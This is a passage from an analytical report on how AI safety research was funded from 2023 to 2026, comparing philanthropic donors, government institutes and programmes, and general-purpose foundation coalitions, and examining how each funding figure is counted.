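| Schmidt Sciences and the GTR fund | $10 million (1.8%) | $30 million (1.6%) |
| The same, plus the OpenAI Foundation | $10 million (1.8%) | $280 million (15%) |
| The same, plus all money advised by Longview and Astralis | $70 million (12%) | $580 million (31%) |

Both the level and the trend of mainstream funders' share depend on who counts as mainstream. On the narrowest definition, the share slipped slightly between 2025 and 2026, because the two funders included increased their giving more slowly than everyone else. Adding the OpenAI Foundation makes the share rise about eightfold. Including the advisers' money as well makes it more than double, although part of that increase comes from the lack of a 2025 figure for Astralis in the table. Depending on the definition, a reader could correctly conclude from the same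 table that nothing has changed or that outsiders will soon pay for a third of the field.

If funders are classified by where their giving began, 15% is the most defensible of the three figures for 2026. But it depends heavily on Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, out of a total of $280 million. Replacing that estimate with the $130 million the foundation had described in June would cut the share to about 9%. The GTR fund's entry of $10 million also looks high, since it is about a year's giving and the fund only opened to applicants in mid-September.

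The 31% figure depends on the stronger assumption that every donor Longview and Astralis advise is an outsider. Some surely are, but both organisations developed with close ties to the older safety funders, and neither publishes a list of donors with the amounts each gave. The figure works better as an upper bound for this table than as an estimate.

Counting all of Coefficient Giving's money as effective altruist could create the opposite problem by hiding some mainstream donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The letter doesn't break down that $200 million by cause. If AI received a proportional share, these other donors gave about $80 million of the $409 million, more than any other funder in the table gave that year. They may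 be new to the field, or they may have supported effective altruism for years.

How Buterin is classified hardly affects these shares, though it once mattered a great deal. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which holds what is left of his 2021 gift. Its eight grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million. Counting all of them as mainstream would raise the narrowest share for that year from 1.8% to 3%.

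The table also leaves out general-purpose foundations, some of which fund AI safety in the narrow sense. The Packard Foundation, an American family foundation, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from several countries to work on AI's risks. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists the second grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", where someone searching for AI safety programmes might not look. There may be many such grants, but it would take more than 120 the size of Packard's latest to equal 1% of the expected total for 2026.

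The table's most serious omission is government funding. Manifund mentions AI Forge, a joint programme of American research agencies, only in a list of funders it left out. Omitting governments makes sense in a guide for applicants, since much state money pays for institutes' own staff. But it means that every percentage above is a share of private money, not of all AI safety funding.

### Did governments overtake philanthropists?

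The optimists' count includes about $339 million in government money across all years. Britain's institute and taskforce account for $159 million of this, and the country's Safeguarded AI programme for another $74 million. Canada, the United States, Australia and the European Union make up the rest.

The claim holds for 2023 on a generous count. Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that year, more than the roughly $80 million that Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund awarded. But this counts the whole £100 million in the year ministers announced it, and the spending would have come later because a new taskforce needs time to hire people and buy computing power.

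By 2025 the claim is no longer credible on these records. Coefficient Giving's two funds list about $409 million for that year, more than the count's $335 million of itemised grants from every kind of funder over two and a half years, and more than all the state money the count records for any year. Coefficient's narrower figure of $351 million also exceeds both amounts, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the larger total includes pandemic work.

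The count missed the surge because of how its compiler handled Coefficient Giving. The itemised sum excludes the donor's annual totals, which the count lists separately and only up to 2024. The 2024 entry is about $28 million and covers only technical safety. Coefficient's own letter gives $46 million for the same category, and its wider total for technical safety, security and training that year was $168 million. Because the count had nearly complete figures for national programmes but only a small sample of the largest philanthropist's grants, it was bound to show governments' share of funding growing.

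The $159 million counted as British state money includes the Alignment Project's roughly $34 million, some of which comes from Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Nobody has published how much each of them contributed, so the government's share can't be separated out.

Governments could still have spent more than private funders if the count missed enough government spending. The count relies mainly on launch announcements and stated programme budgets, so it may miss later spending by the same institutes and research that science and defence agencies fund under other names. But to match the private funders in Manifund's table, governments would have needed to spend about $566 million in 2025, more than one and a half times the count's total for them across all years.

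Governments would need to provide almost $1.3 billion in 2026 for them and the three mainstream funders in the middle row of the table to make up half of all money that year. Governments matter a good deal in particular areas. They supplied roughly $76 million of the $97 million that the count records for testing dangerous capabilities. But the evidence that they have become the field's main source of money comes mostly from one British announcement in 2023.

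### How the older funders grew

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training more than doubled in 2025, from $168 million to $351 million, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The technical safety team's giving rose from $46 million to $157 million between 2024 and 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

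Even Coefficient Giving didn't foresee the size of the jump. In March 2026 it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because its grantmakers had little time and wanted to spend some of it creating new organisations. By September it was making decisions much faster. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's $10 million came through 12 days after the first conversation. Most of the grants above $20 million that it had ever made for global catastrophic risks were from 2026.

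Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff had come to think that AI able to transform the world might arrive within a few years. They also expected a wave of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations to be big enough to use it well. The largest existing donor therefore spent more in preparation for new donors, which raised the 2026 totals before most of those donors had given anything.

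The Survival and Flourishing Fund's annual totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The total rose in 2026 because the fund let another donor, Moskovitz, join its main round for the first time. Manifund reports that Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of the round's recommendations, almost the same as the previous year's total, and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Both men also pay into Lightcone Commons, so the number of funds that a safety group can apply to has grown faster than the number of donors behind them.

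The optimists' comparison of the fund with Britain also no longer holds, because the fund has grown. It now reports a lifetime total of about $216 million, well above Britain's $159 million.

Macroscopic gave $30 million in 2025 and planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. Longview's increase looks similar, from about $60 million for AI to perhaps $200 million. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank, from around $5–6 million a year through 2024 to only $1.2 million recorded in 2025. It closed in August 2026. Its successor started with a seed grant of around $0.9 million and is still looking for donors.

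Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together supplied 94% of the table's total in 2025 and should supply about 74% in 2026. Their share is falling mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis have entered the table, but the four still account for about $830 million of the $1,286 million growth between the two years, or nearly two-thirds. On this evidence, AI safety has far more money than in 2023 and somewhat more varied sources, but most of the increase comes through organisations that were already giving before ChatGPT.

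### A record that could settle it

Recipients could answer most of these questions by publishing what they receive. Epoch AI's page, which gives the source, month and amount of each large donation, is close to the right form. If the hundred or so largest AI safety organisations kept similar lists going back to 2022, anyone could add up what the field received each year. The lists would record a three-year grant as the money arrived and include grants missing from funders' databases. Money that had passed through several funds would count only once, at the organisation that spent it.

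The lists would have to name the original donor, not just the adviser or pooled fund that passed the gift on. Some donors would refuse to be named. The backers announced for Lightcone Commons included two anonymous donors, and tax records wouldn't identify people like them, because American public charities can withhold donors' names from the public copies of their filings. A recipient could protect an anonymous donor and still state whether the money came from a government, a company, a foundation or a private person. It could also state whether the donor had funded AI safety before November 2022, which would be the most useful fact for showing whether the money is new.

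Governments would need to publish a matching record of what they paid out, separating grants to outside researchers from spending on salaries and computing at their own institutes. Trace already combines funders' lists with recipients' disclosures, so it could include such records without much redesign. But too few recipients publish as much as Epoch does.

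## Government money

The grant records undercount government spending partly because much of it is not given as grants. A government can hire its own researchers to test AI models, which gives ministers technical advice and sometimes access to systems that companies keep from other outsiders. It can contract a firm or nonprofit for specific work, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Its research councils can offer open grants, for which scientists propose their own questions and other scientists judge the proposals. A mission agency gives one programme director a budget and wide freedom to pursue a single technical goal. A government can also pool money with companies and foundations and let one team choose the projects.

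A safety nonprofit that lost its main donor could not replace the money from most of these government sources. A contract lasts only as long as the ministry wants what the nonprofit sells. Open grants and pooled funds are the most similar to Coefficient Giving's funding, but in Britain they are much smaller than the budget of the government's own institute.

### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI). These are all the same organisation, so listing £100 million for the taskforce and another £100 million for the institute counts the same money twice.

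AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published figures that are a better guide to the institute's annual cost than the launch sum. As of October 2025, it planned to give AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million over those four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025). If inflation ran at 2%, the £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025–26.

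A year later the government changed course and promised an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the increase in the context of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing.

The Treasury's line on AISI gives no period for the £120 million, so the annual amount is uncertain. The money would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year if spread over the three financial years from April 2027, but would do little more than cover inflation if spread over ten years.

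Most of the money pays for expertise within government. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them, access that few private groups could get however much they spent.

The £120 million is worth about $161 million, slightly more than the optimists' total for AISI and its taskforce across all years. That total evidently omits most of the institute's running costs. But the £66 million is worth about $88 million, roughly a fifth of what Coefficient Giving's two funds list for 2025, so this correction isn't enough to support the claim that governments have overtaken philanthropists.

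The headline figure from the October 2026 budget was more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Less than a quarter of that is clearly for AI safety in the narrow sense: £120 million for AISI and £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. The unit is notable because it gives the government an operational team for loss of control, which many politicians once treated as science fiction.

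Another £165 million goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. This would help as much with a natural outbreak as with a pathogen someone designed using a model. Much of the rest pays for ordinary cyber defence and investment in British companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits, like the computing that Nvidia has promised British researchers, are company support and shouldn't be counted as state spending.

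In the older announcements, AISI's £240 million is part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so adding the two would count the £240 million twice. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, that money is for the AI sector in general, where UKRI's existing work includes detecting faults on railways and analysing brain scans.

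### What outside researchers could apply for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a multi-year programme. Under David Dalrymple's unusually ambitious design, experts would first write a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. An AI would then propose a way to run the system and a proof that its plan stays within those limits. A much simpler program would check the proof, so the operators would not have to trust the AI.

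The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the grid, and nobody knows how to write such a model for a whole society. Safeguarded AI is therefore a long shot of the kind ordinary peer review tends to reject, which is a reason for a mission agency to fund it. But the £59 million helps only researchers whose work fits one director's plan. Most of ARIA's budget, which was £184 million in 2025–26 and should reach £400 million by 2029–30, is unrelated to AI safety.

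The AI Security Institute began its own open grants with a small programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, which cover the effects of AI on infrastructure and society. It received over 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, and an expert panel helped choose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000. A Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse, with £5 million in total according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

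The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is close to how effective altruists define counterfactual value. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This suits universities better than small nonprofits, because a new organisation with no reserves would need another donor to cover its salaries until the government paid.

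The Alignment Project is by far the largest of these schemes. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and by February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth of the fund. The other backers are an odd mixture:

- public bodies, including AISI, ARIA, UKRI and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes
- companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
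- philanthropies and investors, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures (which helps to start new safety organisations) and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usability of results and strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000.

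Three of the awards illustrate the range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should be made to forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict the kind of model it produces.

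Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Ganguli all built their reputations outside the AI safety community. Coefficient Giving could have funded them, but a government scheme advertised to economists and physicists may be more likely to reach researchers like them. This is the best evidence that government money has made the field more varied as well as larger.

It's less clear that the scheme will last. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later announced in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to run other academic grants.

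Together the three AISI schemes offered outsiders at most £36 million, of which companies and philanthropists supplied an unpublished share. Even the full amount is less than 30% of the £126 million that DSIT planned for the institute over 2025–26 and 2026–27.

### The United States

American public funding for AI safety began with help from Open Philanthropy. It gave $5 million to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme of 2023 run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities. The other $15 million was federal money. This suggests that each donated dollar attracted three federal dollars, though the true rate depends on what the NSF would have funded otherwise. If the NSF would have spent the $15 million on similar computer science under another heading, the donation did more to change how the research was labelled than to increase federal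 funding for it.

The American counterpart of AISI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, about an eighth of AISI's £60 million (roughly $80 million). CAISI makes voluntary agreements with companies to test their models, concentrating on risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and it also assesses foreign AI systems. Because it mainly tests and advises, it is not a major source of grants for independent safety groups.

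They might have hoped for more from AI Forge, which the NSF runs with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in collaboration with CAISI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the program. Its three topics are interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and adversarial robustness (making a model withstand deliberate attack). Technical AI safety researchers have studied all three for years.

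The purpose is different, though. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the goal as AI that works reliably in high-stakes settings and stays secure in "contested environments", a military phrase for places where an enemy is trying to interfere. Eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the defence department, intelligence agencies and other parts of government took part in the workshop that defined the research challenges.

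The word "control" has different meanings in Redwood Research's work and in AI Forge. Redwood Research developed AI control as the study of how to prevent harm from a model even if it is deliberately trying to evade its overseers. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call to universities that appeared on LessWrong, gives the objective of control as "ensuring reliable performance". A project on keeping a drone's software within its orders would fit the second meaning and have little to do with the first. Some work will serve both, but counting all of AI Forge as AI safety in the narrow sense would be generous.

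Only American universities can apply. At the information-gathering stage, each had to send a single response authorised by a senior official, and nearly 130 responses arrived. DARPA expected to pay $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. According to Manifund, abstracts for the second funding cycle were due on 6 November 2026, and awards were about $1.5 million each. Ten awards of that size would cost $15 million, about 4% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and training in 2025.

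The nonprofit Riverside Research sends the calls to members of the programme's forum. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so it is too early to judge the research. One-year awards may not suit universities, where a doctoral student needs about five years of funding. DARPA hopes that early results will persuade AI companies to invest in the same topics. If they do, a fairly small public programme could attract a lot of private money, but the companies would then have even more influence over which safety questions academics study.

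### Smaller programmes elsewhere

Outside Britain and the United States, the official sums are modest.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | The Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Four years | The Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | S$50 million | Announced in 2022 | The Digital Trust Centre, Singapore's AI safety institute since 2024 |
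| European Union | €9.08 million | One tender in 2025 | Outside help in assessing risks such as loss of control and biological or chemical misuse |

The Canadian and Australian sums together are worth about $56 million over their full terms, less than AISI gets in a single year. Canada's comes to roughly $7 million a year and Australia's to roughly $5 million. That's enough for an institute to take part in international testing and pay for some research, but not to operate on AISI's scale.

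Singapore's S$50 million is an older budget relabelled as AI safety money. The government announced it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, for research on technologies that help people trust digital systems, such as ways to analyse data without exposing private details. In 2024, the government made the centre funded by this money its AI safety institute. The new role may well have changed the centre's work, but dating the whole sum to 2024 would wrongly suggest that it was a response to ChatGPT.

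The European tender is small but unusually close to AI safety in the narrow sense, because loss of control is one of its stated subjects. It is a contract, so the winners have to deliver what the EU's AI Office asked for. The office also pays staff to enforce the AI Act, but the table doesn't include this regulatory cost.

Pooled funds also make these figures harder to add up. AISI, ARIA, UKRI and the Canadian and Australian institutes all back the Alignment Project. If their contributions came out of the budgets in the table, adding the project's £27 million to those budgets would count the contributions twice.

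### What the new names changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in Munich in February 2025 that AISI would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He called the change the "logical next step" and promised a focus on serious risks with security implications, including cyber-attacks, crime and weapons development. According to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*, the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

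Supporters thought the new name described what the institute already did. Improve the News' *UK* summarises their view that security had always been central to its work and that the name would let Britain protect its citizens while gaining economically from AI. Critics saw the change as a retreat, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's remit. Others suspected that the change was meant to please the new Trump administration, since Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a summit declaration on inclusive AI in Paris a few days earlier.

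The grants made since then support part of each reading. The Systemic Safety Grants, announced under the old name, were the closest of the three schemes to AI and society work, and they are now closed to applications. Under the new name, the institute launched the Challenge Fund, for work on security problems, and the Alignment Project, which has more than five times as much money as the Challenge Fund. Critics who feared that the government would drop social harms had good reason to worry, but the institute funded more AI safety work, in the narrow sense, after the name change than before it.

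Ministers give a commercial reason for this funding. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has called trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". Presenting safety as a way to support growth could make the funding politically durable, but ministers may decide it is no longer needed if businesses adopt AI anyway.

The American renaming in June 2025 was a sharper break. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI's new mandate was to focus on demonstrable risks and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Critics saw this as turning a safety body into a promoter of the industry it was meant to test.

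A mandate to deal with demonstrable risks covers weapons and hacking more easily than loss of control, which people have mostly studied through experiments and argument. But the same administration created AI Forge, whose topics include understanding and controlling models. The change in Washington seems to have altered the justification for this research more than it reduced the funding, partly because there was so little to begin with. Researchers who can describe their work as a contribution to national security may now find more federal funding than in 2023, but those who work on international limits on AI development probably will not.

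### How far effective altruists shaped these bodies

People from the older safety community helped build all of the largest programmes. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy supported for years. ARIA's Dalrymple had been a research fellow in technical AI safety at Oxford. Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy who founded the Alignment Research Center, advised the British taskforce and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute.

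The links extend to organisations. The British taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and the evaluations team of Christiano's research centre. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund backs the project. A movement with a few hundred million dollars a year has therefore had a say in how several governments spend their money, much as Weiss-Blatt and Sacks complain.

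These links are weaker evidence about who controls the budgets. In 2023 few people outside the safety community had spent years studying how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so a government that wanted to do it quickly had few experts to hire. The security services were also involved from the start. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board alongside Christiano. By early 2026 AISI's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Alignment Project's advisers also include a cryptographer and a neuroscientist, and it funded a wide range of academics.

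Earlier donors arguably paid to develop much of the expertise, and governments then hired the experts for their own reasons. If so, grants made before 2023 deserve some of the credit for today's public budgets. Official interest may also not be entirely independent evidence that the risks are serious, because some of the officials held that view before they joined government.

People and ideas also move from government to philanthropically funded organizations. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist before leading Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about twice AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million. A government institute can lose the specialists it trains to philanthropists who pay for larger teams, so governments and philanthropists may compete for the same researchers even where they don't compete to fund the same projects.

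### How easily a new government could cut the money

AISI's best protection is probably its support from both main parties. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, even though within weeks Labour shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative promises for computing projects. In 2026 a new Labour chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute more money in his first budget.

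AISI has little legal protection. It is a directorate of DSIT, so ministers can merge or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. DSIT also warns that its multi-year figures are a guide and that it may move money away from programmes that underspend or disappoint. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a future spending review, which could reopen the plans to 2030. ARIA is safer as an organisation, because the law that created it in 2022 prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. But ARIA could still end Safeguarded AI and spend the money on another subject.

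On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. Congress had not written the American institute into law, so the Commerce Department could change its name and mandate without a vote. AI Forge originated in a Trump administration plan and has one-year awards, so it is also vulnerable to a change of president. Backing from defence officials may help it survive, since military research programmes often outlast the administrations that start them.

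Announcements can't show whether any of this money will last. For Britain, the most useful figures would be AISI's planned and actual spending for each year. DSIT compares the two for its total budget in memoranda that UK Parliament publishes. But the 2025–26 breakdown of capital spending, the category that covers most research, doesn't list AISI separately, although it does list ARIA. A separate line for AISI would show whether the extra £120 million raised the institute's spending or replaced money that DSIT had already planned to give it.

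The figures would also need to separate staff, computing, contracts and outside grants, because AISI's budget could double while its grants to universities and nonprofits fell to zero. In the United States, the equivalent evidence would be a yearly appropriation for CAISI that survives a change of president, and a second year of money for AI Forge projects. The test for Canada's and Australia's institutes will be simpler: whether their governments renew their funding when their first terms end.

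## Large general-purpose foundations

Foundations are in some ways a safer source of money than governments. No election can cut their budgets, and American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion and the MacArthur Foundation about $9 billion, so together they should pay out roughly $1.25 billion a year, two-thirds of what Manifund expects all the private funders in its table to give in 2026. Nearly all of the two foundations' money goes to other causes, but even a small shift towards AI safety would be noticeable in a field this size.

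Ford, MacArthur and many of their peers have announced large sums for AI since 2023, almost all for work on AI and society rather than AI safety. Schmidt Sciences is the main exception among mainstream philanthropies.

### The pledge of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit opened, ten American philanthropies promised to align their AI grants with five priorities that Vice President Kamala Harris had named that day. The priorities were protecting democracy and rights, using AI in the public interest, empowering workers, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and supporting international rules.

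The members publicized a figure of $200 million but described it in different ways. Their joint release, the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, says they were "collectively contributing" more than that amount. The MacArthur Foundation's website describes the ten as "already investing" the money, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also treats it as already being invested. But Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition* (2023) presents it as money the coalition would invest, as does Beasley's (2023) report for the development news site Devex, *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*.

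MacArthur and Open Society are probably closer to the truth, since the joint release described its examples as ongoing work that built on years of investment. If so, most of the $200 million was grants the foundations had already made or planned, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT brought in new money.

The pledge is hard to trace because the joint release named no grantees and gave no amount for any single foundation. The ten promised to meet other groups in 2024 to take stock, but they don't appear to have published a list of grants. Their framework came from a vice president who lost the presidential election a year later. Six of the ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) founded Humanity AI in October 2025, so adding the $200 million to Humanity AI's $500 million may count some long-running grants twice.

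The pledge mentioned "interpretability", and under that heading the foundations described projects to hold companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias, campaign for transparency, and study monopoly in the technology industry. They did not describe research into the inner workings of models, which the term might suggest. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) mentioned steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", but none of the projects in the joint release was clearly about extreme harms.

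### Humanity AI

Humanity AI's ten founders are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Their $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, or $10 million per member. The annual total is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving's two funds list for 2025.

The MacArthur Foundation described the aims in each of the five areas when the coalition launched:

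- **Democracy:** develop new frameworks for AI that protect rights and freedoms.
- **Education:** shape AI in schools and colleges around students' interests.
- **Humanities and culture:** protect artists' work from theft and strengthen their ownership of it.
- **Labour and the economy:** use AI to improve people's work rather than replace them.
- **Security:** hold those who build and deploy AI to the highest safety standards.

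The last of these could easily include dangerous capabilities or loss of control, although the coalition's examples were driverless cars and automated lending.

Members can spend the $500 million through a pooled fund or through "aligned" grants, which each foundation chooses and funds on its own, with input from the others. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled fund as fiscal sponsor, meaning that it lends the coalition its legal status and handles the accounts. The requirement for members is loose enough that a foundation could meet it by funding only the arts. Each must make grants in at least one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

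The MacArthur Foundation has been the most open about its aligned grants. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight of them. The three largest, at $2 million each, went to the AI Now Institute for work on national security, the Brookings Institution for AI policy, and the London School of Economics for a forum on AI and social science. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each. Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each.

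Other members also make their own AI grants. Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026) describes one that will support a network of AI researchers in Atlanta and their work with local communities. A grant like this could count towards the $500 million, or Mellon might have funded it anyway as part of its usual support for universities.

The same doubt applies to the whole $500 million. MacArthur speaks of new investments, but several members had AI programmes before the coalition existed, and each can list a grant as aligned after deciding to make it. Only the pooled fund clearly involves a joint decision. Its first $18 million and MacArthur's $10 million come to less than 6% of the total, more than a year into the five-year period. The real share is presumably higher, because nine other foundations also make grants. Checking would mean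 searching ten foundations' grant records and guessing which grants they count.

### Where the first $18 million went

The coalition announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026. It gave $8 million of the $18 million to organisations it had already chosen and kept the other $10 million for an open call.

Accounts of the $8 million differ because members published different versions of the same announcement, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The Ford Foundation's version is the fullest. It lists ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for a project called AI Civics, which add up to $8 million. The Mellon Foundation's version (2026) names nine of the ten smaller grantees and Omidyar Network's (2026) names seven, but neither funder says its list is complete.

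In *Humanity AI's First $18M*, an article for a company that sells grant-writing software, Griffin (2026) counts $500,000 for each of twelve organisations and then adds the $3 million, which makes $9 million. The mistake probably comes from the coalition's phrase "12 inaugural grantee organizations", which seems to cover the ten smaller grantees plus Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America, the two partners in AI Civics.

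The table classifies these grants as AI safety in the narrow sense, AI and society work, or both, based on each grant's stated purpose and not the grantee's other work. A grant counts as both if its purpose is broad enough to cover either.

| Grantee | Amount | Stated purpose | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Accountability for effects on labour, climate and government | AI and society |
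| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights and liberties | AI and society |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms | AI and society |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Analysis and public discussion of major AI issues | Both |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | Research led by communities | AI and society |
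| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art, technology and collective memory | AI and society |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by companies, academics and civil society | Both |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and support for journalists who cover AI | Both |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges adopting AI | AI and society |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies to account for economic harm | AI and society |
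| AI Civics | $3 million | Giving communities a voice in AI, starting in libraries | AI and society |

None of the grants is for AI safety in the narrow sense. AI and society work received $6.5 million, and the three grants that could cover both areas total $1.5 million. Classifying those three as "both" is generous, since a journalism grant counts as possible safety funding only because a reporter might write about loss of control. Even if all three grantees spent everything on catastrophic risks, the $1.5 million would be less than 0.1% of the private money Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026.

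MacArthur's aligned grants look slightly more promising under the same rule. Again, none is plainly for AI safety, but the grants to AI Now, Brookings, New America and the Pulitzer Center, which total $6 million of the $10 million, have purposes broad enough to include it. New America's grant partly funds a dialogue on AI challenges that countries share, which might well cover catastrophic risks. AI Now's grant for national security work is harder to judge, because AI Now wants AI companies to answer to the public and could pursue that aim in military contracting without studying whether a model might escape control.

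### The open call

Humanity AI chose its first grantees before it had an executive director. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) announced Goldberg's appointment to that role on 29 July. Goldberg had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free public-interest technology, and had worked with residents and officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, on a digital town hall that used AI. Humanity AI's open call, which began six weeks after the announcement, follows a similar idea of letting communities lead.

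Griffin had noticed that none of the first grants addressed security, one of the coalition's areas, and suggested that the open call might fill the gap. But Humanity AI left both security and democracy out of the call. Applications closed on 21 October 2026, and Humanity AI doesn't appear to have announced any winners by early December.

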